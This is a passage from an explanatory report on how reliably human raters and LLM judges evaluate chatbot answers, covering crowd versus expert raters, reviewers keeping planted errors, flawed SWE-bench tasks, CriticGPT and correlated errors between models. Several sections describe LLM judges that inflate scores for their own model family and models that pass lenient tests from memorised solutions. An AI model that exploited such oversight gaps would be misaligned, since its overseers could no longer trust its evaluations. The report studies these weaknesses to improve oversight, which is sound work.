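Still, the professionals' rankings barely changed between the simple scale and MQM, while the crowd's ranking differed from both. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) offers a reason why crowds had seemed adequate. The studies supporting crowd evaluation had used older translation systems, and their findings might not carry over to better ones. Crowds have probably become less adequate for judging chatbots too as chatbots have improved, because plausible mistakes are harder to spot than nonsense and may take an expert to notice, such as a pharmacist for a mistake about a drug.

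In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a larger group of crowd workers judge 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The judges answered 21 questions about the conversations, such as whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Agreement among the experts, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 depending on the question, with a median of 0.58.

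The kappas between crowd workers and experts correlated only weakly (0.17) with the kappas among the experts. If some questions were simply harder for everybody, the correlation should have been higher. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers tend not to read complex guidelines. They also note that most people write only moderately empathic messages when asked to comfort someone, and so may not recognise better ones.

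*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a similar gap for the labelling of social science texts. In the study, 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts, half easy and half difficult. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and ran several checks for bots and poor data. Even so, on both clear and unclear tasks, the crowd workers agreed less with the study's other human coders than those coders agreed with each other.

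Experts can also lose their advantage over lay judges. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), judges with professional training in writing preferred human passages to AI ones for quality in 82.7% of comparisons, while lay judges did so in 44.0%. After the researchers fine-tuned the AI on particular authors' books, the experts preferred the human passage in only 37.8% of comparisons, and the gap between the groups fell from 38.7 points to 6.7. The experts may have been relying on clichés and awkward phrasing, which the training removed. An expert auditor who relies on similar signs of AI writing could misjudge the output of a model that no longer produces them.

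Both groups of judges were expressing a taste, so neither was wrong about the writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that trained readers agreed with one another more about quality (kappa of 0.41) than college-educated general readers did (0.08). But a company whose users are mostly general readers might reasonably prefer the general readers' judgment.

### Reviewers who accept what they are shown

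Many companies have experts review work that someone else has already rated. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of review with 18 professional translators at Google's request. A translator marked the errors in a translation, and then the same person or a colleague reviewed the marks and could delete, change or add to them.

To test whether reviewers trusted existing marks too much, the researchers planted false ones. In one document per language pair, they labelled a random stretch of one or two words in each segment as a major error, avoiding anything that any of three translators had marked. They mixed these labels with the real marks of the translator who had found the most errors, to make the false ones harder to notice.

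| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| False errors kept unchanged, median reviewer | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| False errors kept unchanged, average | 12.8% | 24.8% |

Riley and colleagues had expected figures near zero. The averages are higher than the medians because a few reviewers accepted many of the false errors, including one English–German reviewer who kept 78.8% of them. The data come from only two documents, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. However, the reviewers were professionals who do this work regularly, and a company would have had no reason to suspect the English–German reviewer until it planted false errors.

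The planted marks were false alarms, which a reviewer can correct by deleting them. A rater who passes a false answer leaves no mark, so the reviewer has to find the error unaided. Results for finding missed errors are more encouraging. People reviewing a colleague's work added 59% as many error marks as the colleague had made for Chinese to English, and 55% for English to German. Even people reviewing their own work added 30% and 41%, respectively. Riley and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a second pass is finding errors that the first pass missed. These additions also mean that a single careful pass by a professional misses many errors.

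They also found that marks from two separate groups of translators agreed more after review. For English to German, the groups ranked pairs of translations the same way 57% of the time before review and up to 66% after it. The researchers take this as a sign of higher quality, which is plausible because the groups did not see each other's marks. However, both groups could still have overlooked the same errors.

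*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which many mistakes remained after review by a second expert. The researchers designed DataRubrics, a scheme for recording how a dataset was built, for instance whether people or models labelled it. A specialist applied the scheme to each of 100 papers, and another expert then checked the annotations and corrected any problems. When the researchers rechecked 100 of the finished annotations, they found that 26% were still wrong. In many of these, annotators had made the same mistake of recording labels written by people as the work of a model.

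With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 35%. Winata and colleagues also used the output of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, in the recheck, and automatic evaluation made similar misclassifications, so the recheck is not fully reliable. The task was to find facts in long papers, not to rate a chatbot's answers, but reviewing a rating often involves the same kind of work, because the reviewer has to return to the source and look for a detail that the first person missed.

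A company can reduce this dependence on the first verdict by hiding it. If a pharmacist sees only the warfarin answer, and not that a rater has marked it accurate, she can't simply agree with the rater. The drawback is that she has to judge the whole answer from scratch.

### Coding tasks that passed three reviewers

The best-documented failure of human checking involves SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks. Each task gives a model a description of a real software problem, and hidden tests check whether the model's code solves it. In 2024, OpenAI had people screen the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. These people were checking tasks rather than rating chatbot answers, but the quality controls were similar to those used for raters and stricter than most.

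*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks by hand and used them as an entrance test for reviewers. The 93 developers who passed were experienced in Python, but not necessarily in the software they were reviewing. Each of 1,699 tasks went to three developers, who checked it separately, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them reported a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked 500 of the remainder to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the new one. Its success rate also rose within individual levels of difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed many impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

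In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were still flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. They extrapolated from these results to the rest of the set and cited the three-person screening as the main reason for confidence.

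OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) were flawed. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

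The auditors looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole set. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16.4% of the 500, well above Brand and Denain's estimate. Brand and Denain also judged strictly, so the gap may be due to the larger sample and the number of people who examined each task.

The original reviewers could have missed these flaws through independent mistakes or a shared blind spot. OpenAI had discarded about 1,160 tasks. If those were all truly flawed and each reviewer independently missed four flaws in ten, all three would miss 6.4% of flaws (0.4³), or about 80 tasks, which is very close to what the audit found. A shared blind spot is possible because a developer who doesn't know the software may find it hard to imagine a correct solution that the tests would reject. Either way, three trained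 people looked at each of these tasks and none reported a serious flaw.

Checking only the tasks a model fails also misses flaws that help it pass. If a test is too lenient, a wrong solution passes and the task looks fine. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, so they might pass an unfair task from memory.

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended another set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the newer set's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were classified as broken. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the number was 249. The engineers formed their own opinion before they saw the automatic analysis, which should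 have limited the kind of deference that Riley and colleagues found. They reported tests that were too lenient in 9.4% of the whole set, more than twice as often as the agents did. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the total could be higher.

### What each control finds, and what it costs

The controls differ in which shared errors they can find and in how their cost grows. Some of the costs in the table are simple illustrations from the examples above.

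| Control | Shared errors it can find | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Errors that the test covers, if the key is right | 20 questions at 15 minutes each take 5 hours per rater |
| Random expert audit | Errors the expert recognises, if they are common enough | About 300 checks for an error in 1% of answers |
| Audit of a suspected slice | Rarer errors, if someone suspects the right slice | 14 checks in the drug-interaction example |
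| Review of every rating | Errors the reviewer neither shares nor accepts on trust | One more judgement per rating |
| Experts as raters | Errors due to lack of knowledge | 951 to 3,720 ratings per translation system |

The last figure is Freitag and colleagues' estimate of how many professional ratings a reliable ranking needs. The lower end is for English to German and the upper end is for Chinese to English. At GlobalLogic's lowest rate of $16 an hour, the 20 test questions would cost $80 per rater, or $800,000 for a workforce of 10,000. The cost of a random audit doesn't depend on the number of raters. If each check took an hour, roughly the time experts spent on a GDPval comparison, 300 checks would take one expert about eight weeks.

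Auditing a suspected slice of the data is by far the cheapest way to confirm a shared error, but the company has to know which slice to suspect. Test questions can help identify it if someone counts failures by question as well as by rater. If 70 of 100 raters fail a question about warfarin, either the answer key is wrong or most of the raters share a mistake, and a pharmacist could find out which in a few minutes. A company that counts only each rater's failures will see 70 people with one wrong answer each, most of whom will pass. If it wants only questions with highly certain answers, it may well drop the warfarin question because so many people got it wrong.

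## AI systems as second raters

A language model can read every answer, whereas an expert can check a few hundred. Google Cloud's *Prompting for judge model customization* recommends using a model because human judges can be expensive and slow.

A company can use a model as a second rater by making it a judge or a critic. An LLM judge scores an answer or picks the better of two. A critic points out possible faults, and a human rater reads its comments and decides on the score. On the warfarin question, a good judge would give the confident answer a 2, while a good critic would write that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. A judge's mistakes go straight into the data. The rater can reject a critic's mistakes first, but she may not know enough to recognize that a plausible complaint is false.

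How much either one adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first rater. If a human and a model each miss a share $p$ of the false answers, and their misses have a correlation of $r$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose a human rater and an AI second rater each miss 40% of faulty answers. Together they miss 16% if their misses are independent, about 26% if the correlation between their misses is 0.4, and 40% if they always miss the same answers.

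### A critic for human raters

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, so its scores are out of date, but the experiments directly tested whether a model finds errors that human raters miss.

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic model missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that ranked highly. Because the inserted bugs were known, critiques could be checked against them. Contractors agreed with one another much more about whether a critique had found a known bug than about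 whether it was thorough or petty.

Other contractors reviewed the altered code without help. They came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, each caught many more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular software libraries.

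The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had marked "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again, using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

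The two percentages are not quite comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and some contractors may have believed false complaints. But CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that a human rater had passed, and a second human without its help would probably have passed most of them too.

CriticGPT's critiques also included invented bugs and trivial objections much more often than people's did. Longer critiques listed more real bugs and more imaginary ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit them, they made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone and were about as thorough. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but added their own less often. CriticGPT's comments therefore largely determined which faults the contractors considered, and the contractors may have trusted some of those comments too readily, as the translators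 did with planted errors.

In one experiment, an early AI critic did not significantly help contractors judge code. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. One solution had passed the problem's tests and the other had failed. The critic could not spot the bugs. The researchers had generated many attempts at each problem to get a correct solution but had used little computing power on the critiques, so a critic given more might have done better.

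Asking a model to name a specific fault can reveal errors that a similar model's overall verdict misses. The researchers trained separate classifiers to predict only whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, which is closer to a judge's task. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help produce better models. They warn that AI critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. If every rater reads comments from the same critic, they can all repeat its mistakes.

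Models have become much better at coding since then, but AI reviewers still miss faults that people find, as they did in OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro.

### What LLM judges favour

Human raters tend to favour assertive and long answers, and some LLM judges also favour long ones. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judge models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer versions of an answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. A judge that favours shorter answers can be a useful check on human raters, because its disagreement with them will draw attention to long, wrong answers.

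Most of the judges preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose. Soumik's measure of this style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while the bias from the order of the two answers was at most 0.04. Changes to the judging procedure helped some models, and the best one raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points, but the best combination of judge and procedure reached only 71.0% agreement, with a kappa of 0.549.

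LLM judges can also favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine LLM judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers, using a method that separates favouritism from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave inflated scores to their own answers and to those of other models in their own model families. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found a related bias in search, where LLM judges favoured rankings produced by other language models.

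An AI judge's scores for different qualities may contain little separate information. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that uses LLM judges, and found correlations above 0.93 between scores on supposedly different criteria. Human crowd workers similarly marked irrelevant answers as less factual. If a judge's accuracy score is nearly a copy of its style score, a high accuracy score is weak evidence that the facts are right.

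### Errors that models share

Using a judge from another company should reduce favouritism, but it doesn't make the judge's errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On a public HuggingFace leaderboard of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a public Stanford leaderboard of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

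Models from the same company shared more errors, but the difference was only about 7 percentage points on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 2 on Stanford's. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

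Some of this agreement may come from the test itself. A tempting wrong option can mislead people as well as models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. Either cause is still a problem for a company that treats agreement between models as proof that an answer is correct.

Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge, which marked another model's answer correct if it matched its own. Every judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself and underrated those that were more accurate. A made-up example with 100 questions, of which the judge knows 80, demonstrates why:

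| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Model and judge both right | 57 | 78 |
| Model and judge both wrong | 17 | 8 |
| Both wrong with the same answer (60%) | 10 | 5 |
| Correct according to the judge | 67 | 83 |

The judge marks 10 of the weaker model's wrong answers as correct because it makes the same mistakes, and marks 12 of the stronger model's right answers as wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The measured gap between the models is 16 points, while the true gap is 30.

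In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to rating a chatbot's answers. For two models from different companies, departures from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. That figure probably overstates how similar the models' errors were, because an error in the human rating would make both models appear to depart from it in the same direction.

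*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between two models with a statistic like Cohen's kappa. It defines chance agreement as how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would give the same answer. For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree on about 65% of them. If the pair actually agrees on 85%, the statistic is 0.57. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

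Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, relying on their own knowledge. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, which could also explain the higher scores, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

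Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. These results are correlations, so they don't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, and the similarity measure relies on multiple-choice questions. If the trend has continued, today's judges and the models they assess make more similar mistakes than those in the study did, even if the judges make fewer mistakes overall.

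*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. In the panel of four generalists and a pharmacist, this would reduce the generalists' combined weight, and counting them as a single judge would produce a tie. However, judges also agree when they are all correct, and without an answer key, a company can't easily tell whether the generalists share a mistake or are right.

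### Corrections that judges do not recognise

A user who replies that an answer is wrong may have information that both the model and the LLM judge lack. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) asked in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* whether models can use such replies and whether LLM judges detect the improvement.

Gemini 3 Flash inserted four types of fault, such as reversed cause and effect or a missing essential detail, into answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, producing 2,000 faulty answers. It also wrote a comment, as if from a user, explaining how to fix each fault. Two models then revised every answer, once with the comment and once without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which revision was better.

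| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 77.9% |
| Fault fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 42.7% |
| Judge preferred revision with feedback | 27.2% | 51.2% |
| Judge preferred revision without feedback | 37.8% | 34.3% |

The judge more often preferred the revisions that Gemini 3 Flash made without feedback, although these fixed fewer faults. For Qwen, a much smaller model, it preferred the revisions made with feedback. In 1,000 real conversations, it preferred the revisions that both models made without feedback.

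This preference can be right when both revisions fix the fault, since the one made without feedback may be better in other respects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed it. The judge chose that revision in 80.9% of such cases for Qwen, but in only 54.6% of the 205 cases for Gemini 3 Flash. In the rest, it chose the faulty revision or called a tie.

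The judge could usually recognise the faults when nothing else had changed. When shown an original answer next to its corrupted version, it failed to choose the original less than 2% of the time on average, which is too rare to explain its 93 failures in the 205 cases. More likely, other changes to the answer distracted it. Revisions without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, and the researchers conclude that the judge favoured stylistic edits.

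The judge also did worse on faults that a similar model could not find by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same fault without help, but 72.2% of the time if it had needed feedback. A model that overlooks a fault when revising an answer is therefore more likely to overlook it when judging one.

An LLM also decided whether each fault had been fixed, though it was told what the fix should be. Its verdicts matched human ones well on the inserted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24), so the results for real conversations are much less certain. On those conversations, the judge chose the supposedly fixed revision only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. The researchers did not have people compare the pairs of revisions, because this proved too difficult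 in a small trial.

The comments in the main experiment also came from the model that had inserted the faults, so they were always well informed. Real users can be mistaken, or object to an answer just because it doesn't suit them. In the real conversations, an automatic filter kept only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. But even a comment that only said the answer was wrong, roughly what a thumbs down conveys, raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate of fixes from 86.3% to 89.7%. A company that relied on an LLM judge to decide whether user feedback was worth using could easily discard helpful corrections.

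### Auditing a judge

In October 2026, Google published guidance on checking LLM judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, the guidance advises companies to have the judge score the same answer several times, compare its verdicts with those of human experts, and use more than one judge.

Repeated scoring detects random error. Large swings between scores suggest ambiguous scoring instructions. But a judge that gives the confident warfarin answer a 6 every time would pass this check.

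Google recommends a statistic that corrects for chance when comparing the judge with experts, so that a lenient judge doesn't look accurate just because most of the answers are acceptable. This comparison can catch errors that the judge shares with ordinary raters, as long as the experts don't share them too.

The sample also has to be large enough. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a separate guide for software developers, suggests 30 to 50 examples rated by people. Fifty examples are enough to reject a bad judge, but too few to establish that a judge is reliable on questions about drugs. If a judge agrees with people on 45 of 50 examples, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 78% to 97%, and an error that affects 1% of answers has only a 39% chance of appearing in the sample.

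The advice to use several judges has two versions. In the first, each judge scores a single quality, such as accuracy or tone, so that good formatting is less likely to raise the accuracy score. This is a sensible response to the correlations above 0.93 in Arena-Hard Auto, although polished writing might still affect the score from a judge asked only about accuracy. In the second, at least two different models score the same answer and the company compares their scores. Disagreement is a good reason to look at the answer more closely, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because models often share mistakes.

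### Correcting the average score

Kim and colleagues advise calibrating a judge for each model that it assesses, using answers whose correct verdict is known. One way to correct a judge's average is a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores all $N$ answers, and people also rate a random sample of $n$ of them. If $f$ is the judge's score and $h$ is the human one, the estimate is

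$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average over all the answers. The second is the average gap between the human and the judge on the sample.

Suppose that a company has 10,000 answers, of which 7,000 are acceptable:

| Type of answer | Number | Judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 7,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong but confident | 1,000 | Pass | Pass |
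| Wrong in a way that only people notice | 800 | Pass | Fail |
| Plainly wrong | 1,200 | Fail | Fail |

The judge passes 88% of the answers. In a typical random sample of 500, it passes 440 and the human raters pass 400, so the average gap is −8 percentage points. Adding this gap to 88% gives a corrected estimate of 80%. The human raters would have reported the same figure if they had rated all 10,000 answers, but the true figure is 70%.

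The algebra is the same for any such errors. If $t$ is the true average, $g$ is the judge's average error and $b$ is the error that the human raters share, the method gives on average

$$(t + g) + \big[(t + b) - (t + g)\big] = t + b$$

The judge's error cancels and the human error remains.

The method does make the estimate more precise. With 500 human ratings alone, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.5 points. Adding the judge's scores reduces it to about 2.5 points, which would otherwise take about 1,000 human ratings. But the company would then report that between 77.5% and 82.5% of its answers are acceptable, when the true figure is 70%.

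If experts who recognise the confident errors rate the sample instead, they pass about 350 of the 500 answers. The average gap is then −18 points, so the estimate is 88% − 18%, or 70%. The company needs 500 expert ratings rather than 10,000. At an hour each, those 500 would still take one expert about three months.

Prediction-powered inference corrects only the average, not the judge's individual scores. If the company trains a reward model on those scores, the 1,000 confident, wrong answers will still count as good.

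## What a summary score shows and hides

A company can use an aggregated metric to tell whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. This works well when a change affects many answers a little, but badly when it affects a few answers a lot.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose that 95% of the old version's answers are acceptable, and 92% of the new one's. A rater who reads 20 answers from each can expect to find one bad answer from the old version and one or two from the new, so she can't tell the versions apart. With 2,000 ratings of each version, the standard error of the difference (roughly how far chance alone typically moves it) is

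$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

or about 0.8 percentage points. A drop of three points is nearly four times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Giving both versions the same questions helps further, because neither can get an easier set. If 100 of the 2,000 answers get worse and 40 get better, the gap is still three points, but the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

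A comparison can also rank two versions correctly when raters make the same error equally on both. If raters overlook half of each version's bad answers, they report 97.5% for the old version and 96% for the new one. The gap is half its true size, but the better version still scores higher. If they overlook half of the old version's bad answers but three-quarters of the new version's, because the new one sounds more confident, they report 98% for the new version and rank it above the old one even though it is worse.

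OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a useful comparison. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from GPT-5 and earlier models in serious mental-health situations, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of conversation. But these experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so one expert's verdict on one response was not very reliable.

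If that disagreement was random, it probably made the improvement look smaller than it was. Two raters who each independently misjudge 15% of responses will agree 74.5% of the time. If the true share of undesired responses falls from 40% to 20%, they will report a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of about a third instead of a half.

A shared opinion could have the opposite effect. Clinicians from the same OpenAI network also wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts. If the writers and raters shared a mistaken idea of a good reply, and the new model learned it, the raters would probably have rated the mistake as an improvement.

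### How a slice disappears

Now suppose that questions about drug interactions make up 1% of traffic, and an update cuts the share of acceptable answers to them from 95% to 45%. Everything else stays at 95%. The overall score becomes

$$0.99 \times 95\% + 0.01 \times 45\% = 94.5\%$$

The fall of half a point is about one standard error for 2,000 ratings, so the company would have little reason to investigate it. If the company compared separate samples from the two versions, it would need about 16,000 ratings of each for the fall to reach two standard errors. A small improvement elsewhere could also hide the fall. If the acceptable share of the other 99% of answers rose from 95% to 96%, the overall score would rise to 95.5%.

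The 2,000 ratings already contain the evidence. About 20 of them concern drug interactions, and the expected number of bad answers among those 20 rises from 1 to 11, a difference of about four standard errors. The company will see this difference only if it scores those 20 ratings separately.

Checking many slices also produces some false alarms. If a company divides its 2,000 ratings into 100 subjects and investigates any subject with at least four bad answers out of 20, it will flag one or two subjects by chance alone. The rule would almost certainly catch the drug questions, but it would catch a moderate decline, such as a drop from 95% to 85% acceptable answers in a slice, only about a third of the time.

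Another option is to average the scores of different subjects, giving each subject equal weight however common it is. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that averages over all cases can hide poor performance on rare categories. If drug interactions were one of ten equally weighted subjects, the fall from 95% to 45% would lower the average by five points. But somebody still has to decide to make drug interactions a separate subject. If they were included in a broad subject such as "health", the bad answers could be hidden just as they were in the total.

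Splitting the score by subject also helps only if raters notice the errors. If they pass nine out of ten bad answers about drugs, they will reject only 5.5% of the answers on that subject, although 55% are unacceptable. The subject would then score 94.5%, close to the true score of every other subject.

Preference comparisons can miss improvements to a slice for the same reason. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, such as signs of self-harm scattered across messages. In internal tests on everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the feature. That was a good result, since the feature didn't make ordinary chats worse. But a company that judged it only by its overall win rate would have had no reason to keep it.

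### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Very rare errors are also hard to count. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. Raters flag 90% of the dangerous answers (their sensitivity) and correctly pass 99% of the harmless ones (their specificity). Out of 100,000 answers, they produce these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous answers | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless answers | 999 | 98,901 |

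The raters report that 1.1% of answers are dangerous, about eleven times the true figure. Only 8% of the answers they flag are dangerous. If an update doubled the number of dangerous answers, the reported share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, which a company could easily mistake for random variation.

These raters judge 99.0% of the answers correctly, but a rater who passed every answer unread would have a higher overall accuracy, 99.9%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that Brodersen and colleagues recommended balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for classes of unequal size. On this measure, the working raters score 94.5% and the rater who reads nothing would score 50%.

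A company that knows both rates can correct the reported share:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In this case, that gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%.

But the correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity. If the company believes specificity is 99.1% when it is really 99.0%, the formula gives 0.21%, twice the true share. If it believes specificity is 98.9%, the formula gives a negative number. To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a point, the company would need about 38,000 answers it knows are harmless.

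The company has to measure sensitivity on answers known to be dangerous, including the kinds of errors that raters overlook. If it tests raters only on obvious mistakes, such as a dose ten times too high, it may measure 90% sensitivity even if the raters approve every confident but dangerous answer about warfarin and ibuprofen.

In practice, it may be easier to have an expert review all 1,089 flagged answers. She would find the 90 dangerous ones, giving an estimate of 0.09%, very close to the true rate. The ten that the raters passed are much harder to find, because they are among nearly 99,000 unflagged answers. An expert would have to check roughly 30,000 of these at random for a 95% chance of seeing even one. This method therefore works well only for dangers that raters usually recognise.

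### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

In the same October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated how often conversations with ChatGPT show signs of serious distress:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

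Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) reports these percentages alongside ChatGPT's total of 800 million weekly users. Of that total, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

At these rates, small measurement errors matter a great deal. OpenAI acknowledges this and compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases. In the post, OpenAI does not report the sensitivity or specificity of its detection system, or explain whether its estimates correct for false positives.

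If 0.01% is the share of messages that the system flagged, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 10,000 harmless messages. Even a system with so few false alarms could produce a misleading figure. If it wrongly flagged one in 20,000 harmless messages and caught 90% of the real cases, the true share of real cases would be about 0.006%. If it raised no false alarms but caught only half the real cases, the true share would be 0.02%.

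Errors can also accumulate when a company counts users instead of messages. Suppose it counts anyone with at least one flagged message, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week. One false alarm per 100,000 messages would then wrongly flag 0.05% of users, which would account for most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may well count users more carefully, but outsiders can't tell from the published figures.

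The clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% doesn't fill this gap. They were judging whether the model's response was desirable, not whether the user was in crisis, and OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations. They would probably agree far more often that an ordinary conversation, such as a request for a recipe, showed no sign of psychosis. But at that rate of agreement, experts often differ over whether ChatGPT handled a conversation well, even after the system has found the right one.

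OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially. To avoid relying on them alone, it also tests models on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each type of distress. On the mental-health set, an automated grader judged 92% of the updated GPT-5's responses compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that these tests don't represent ordinary traffic, since it picked conversations in which the model was likely to fail. A company can therefore use them to see whether a model has improved, but not to estimate how common a problem is.

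### The people behind a majority label

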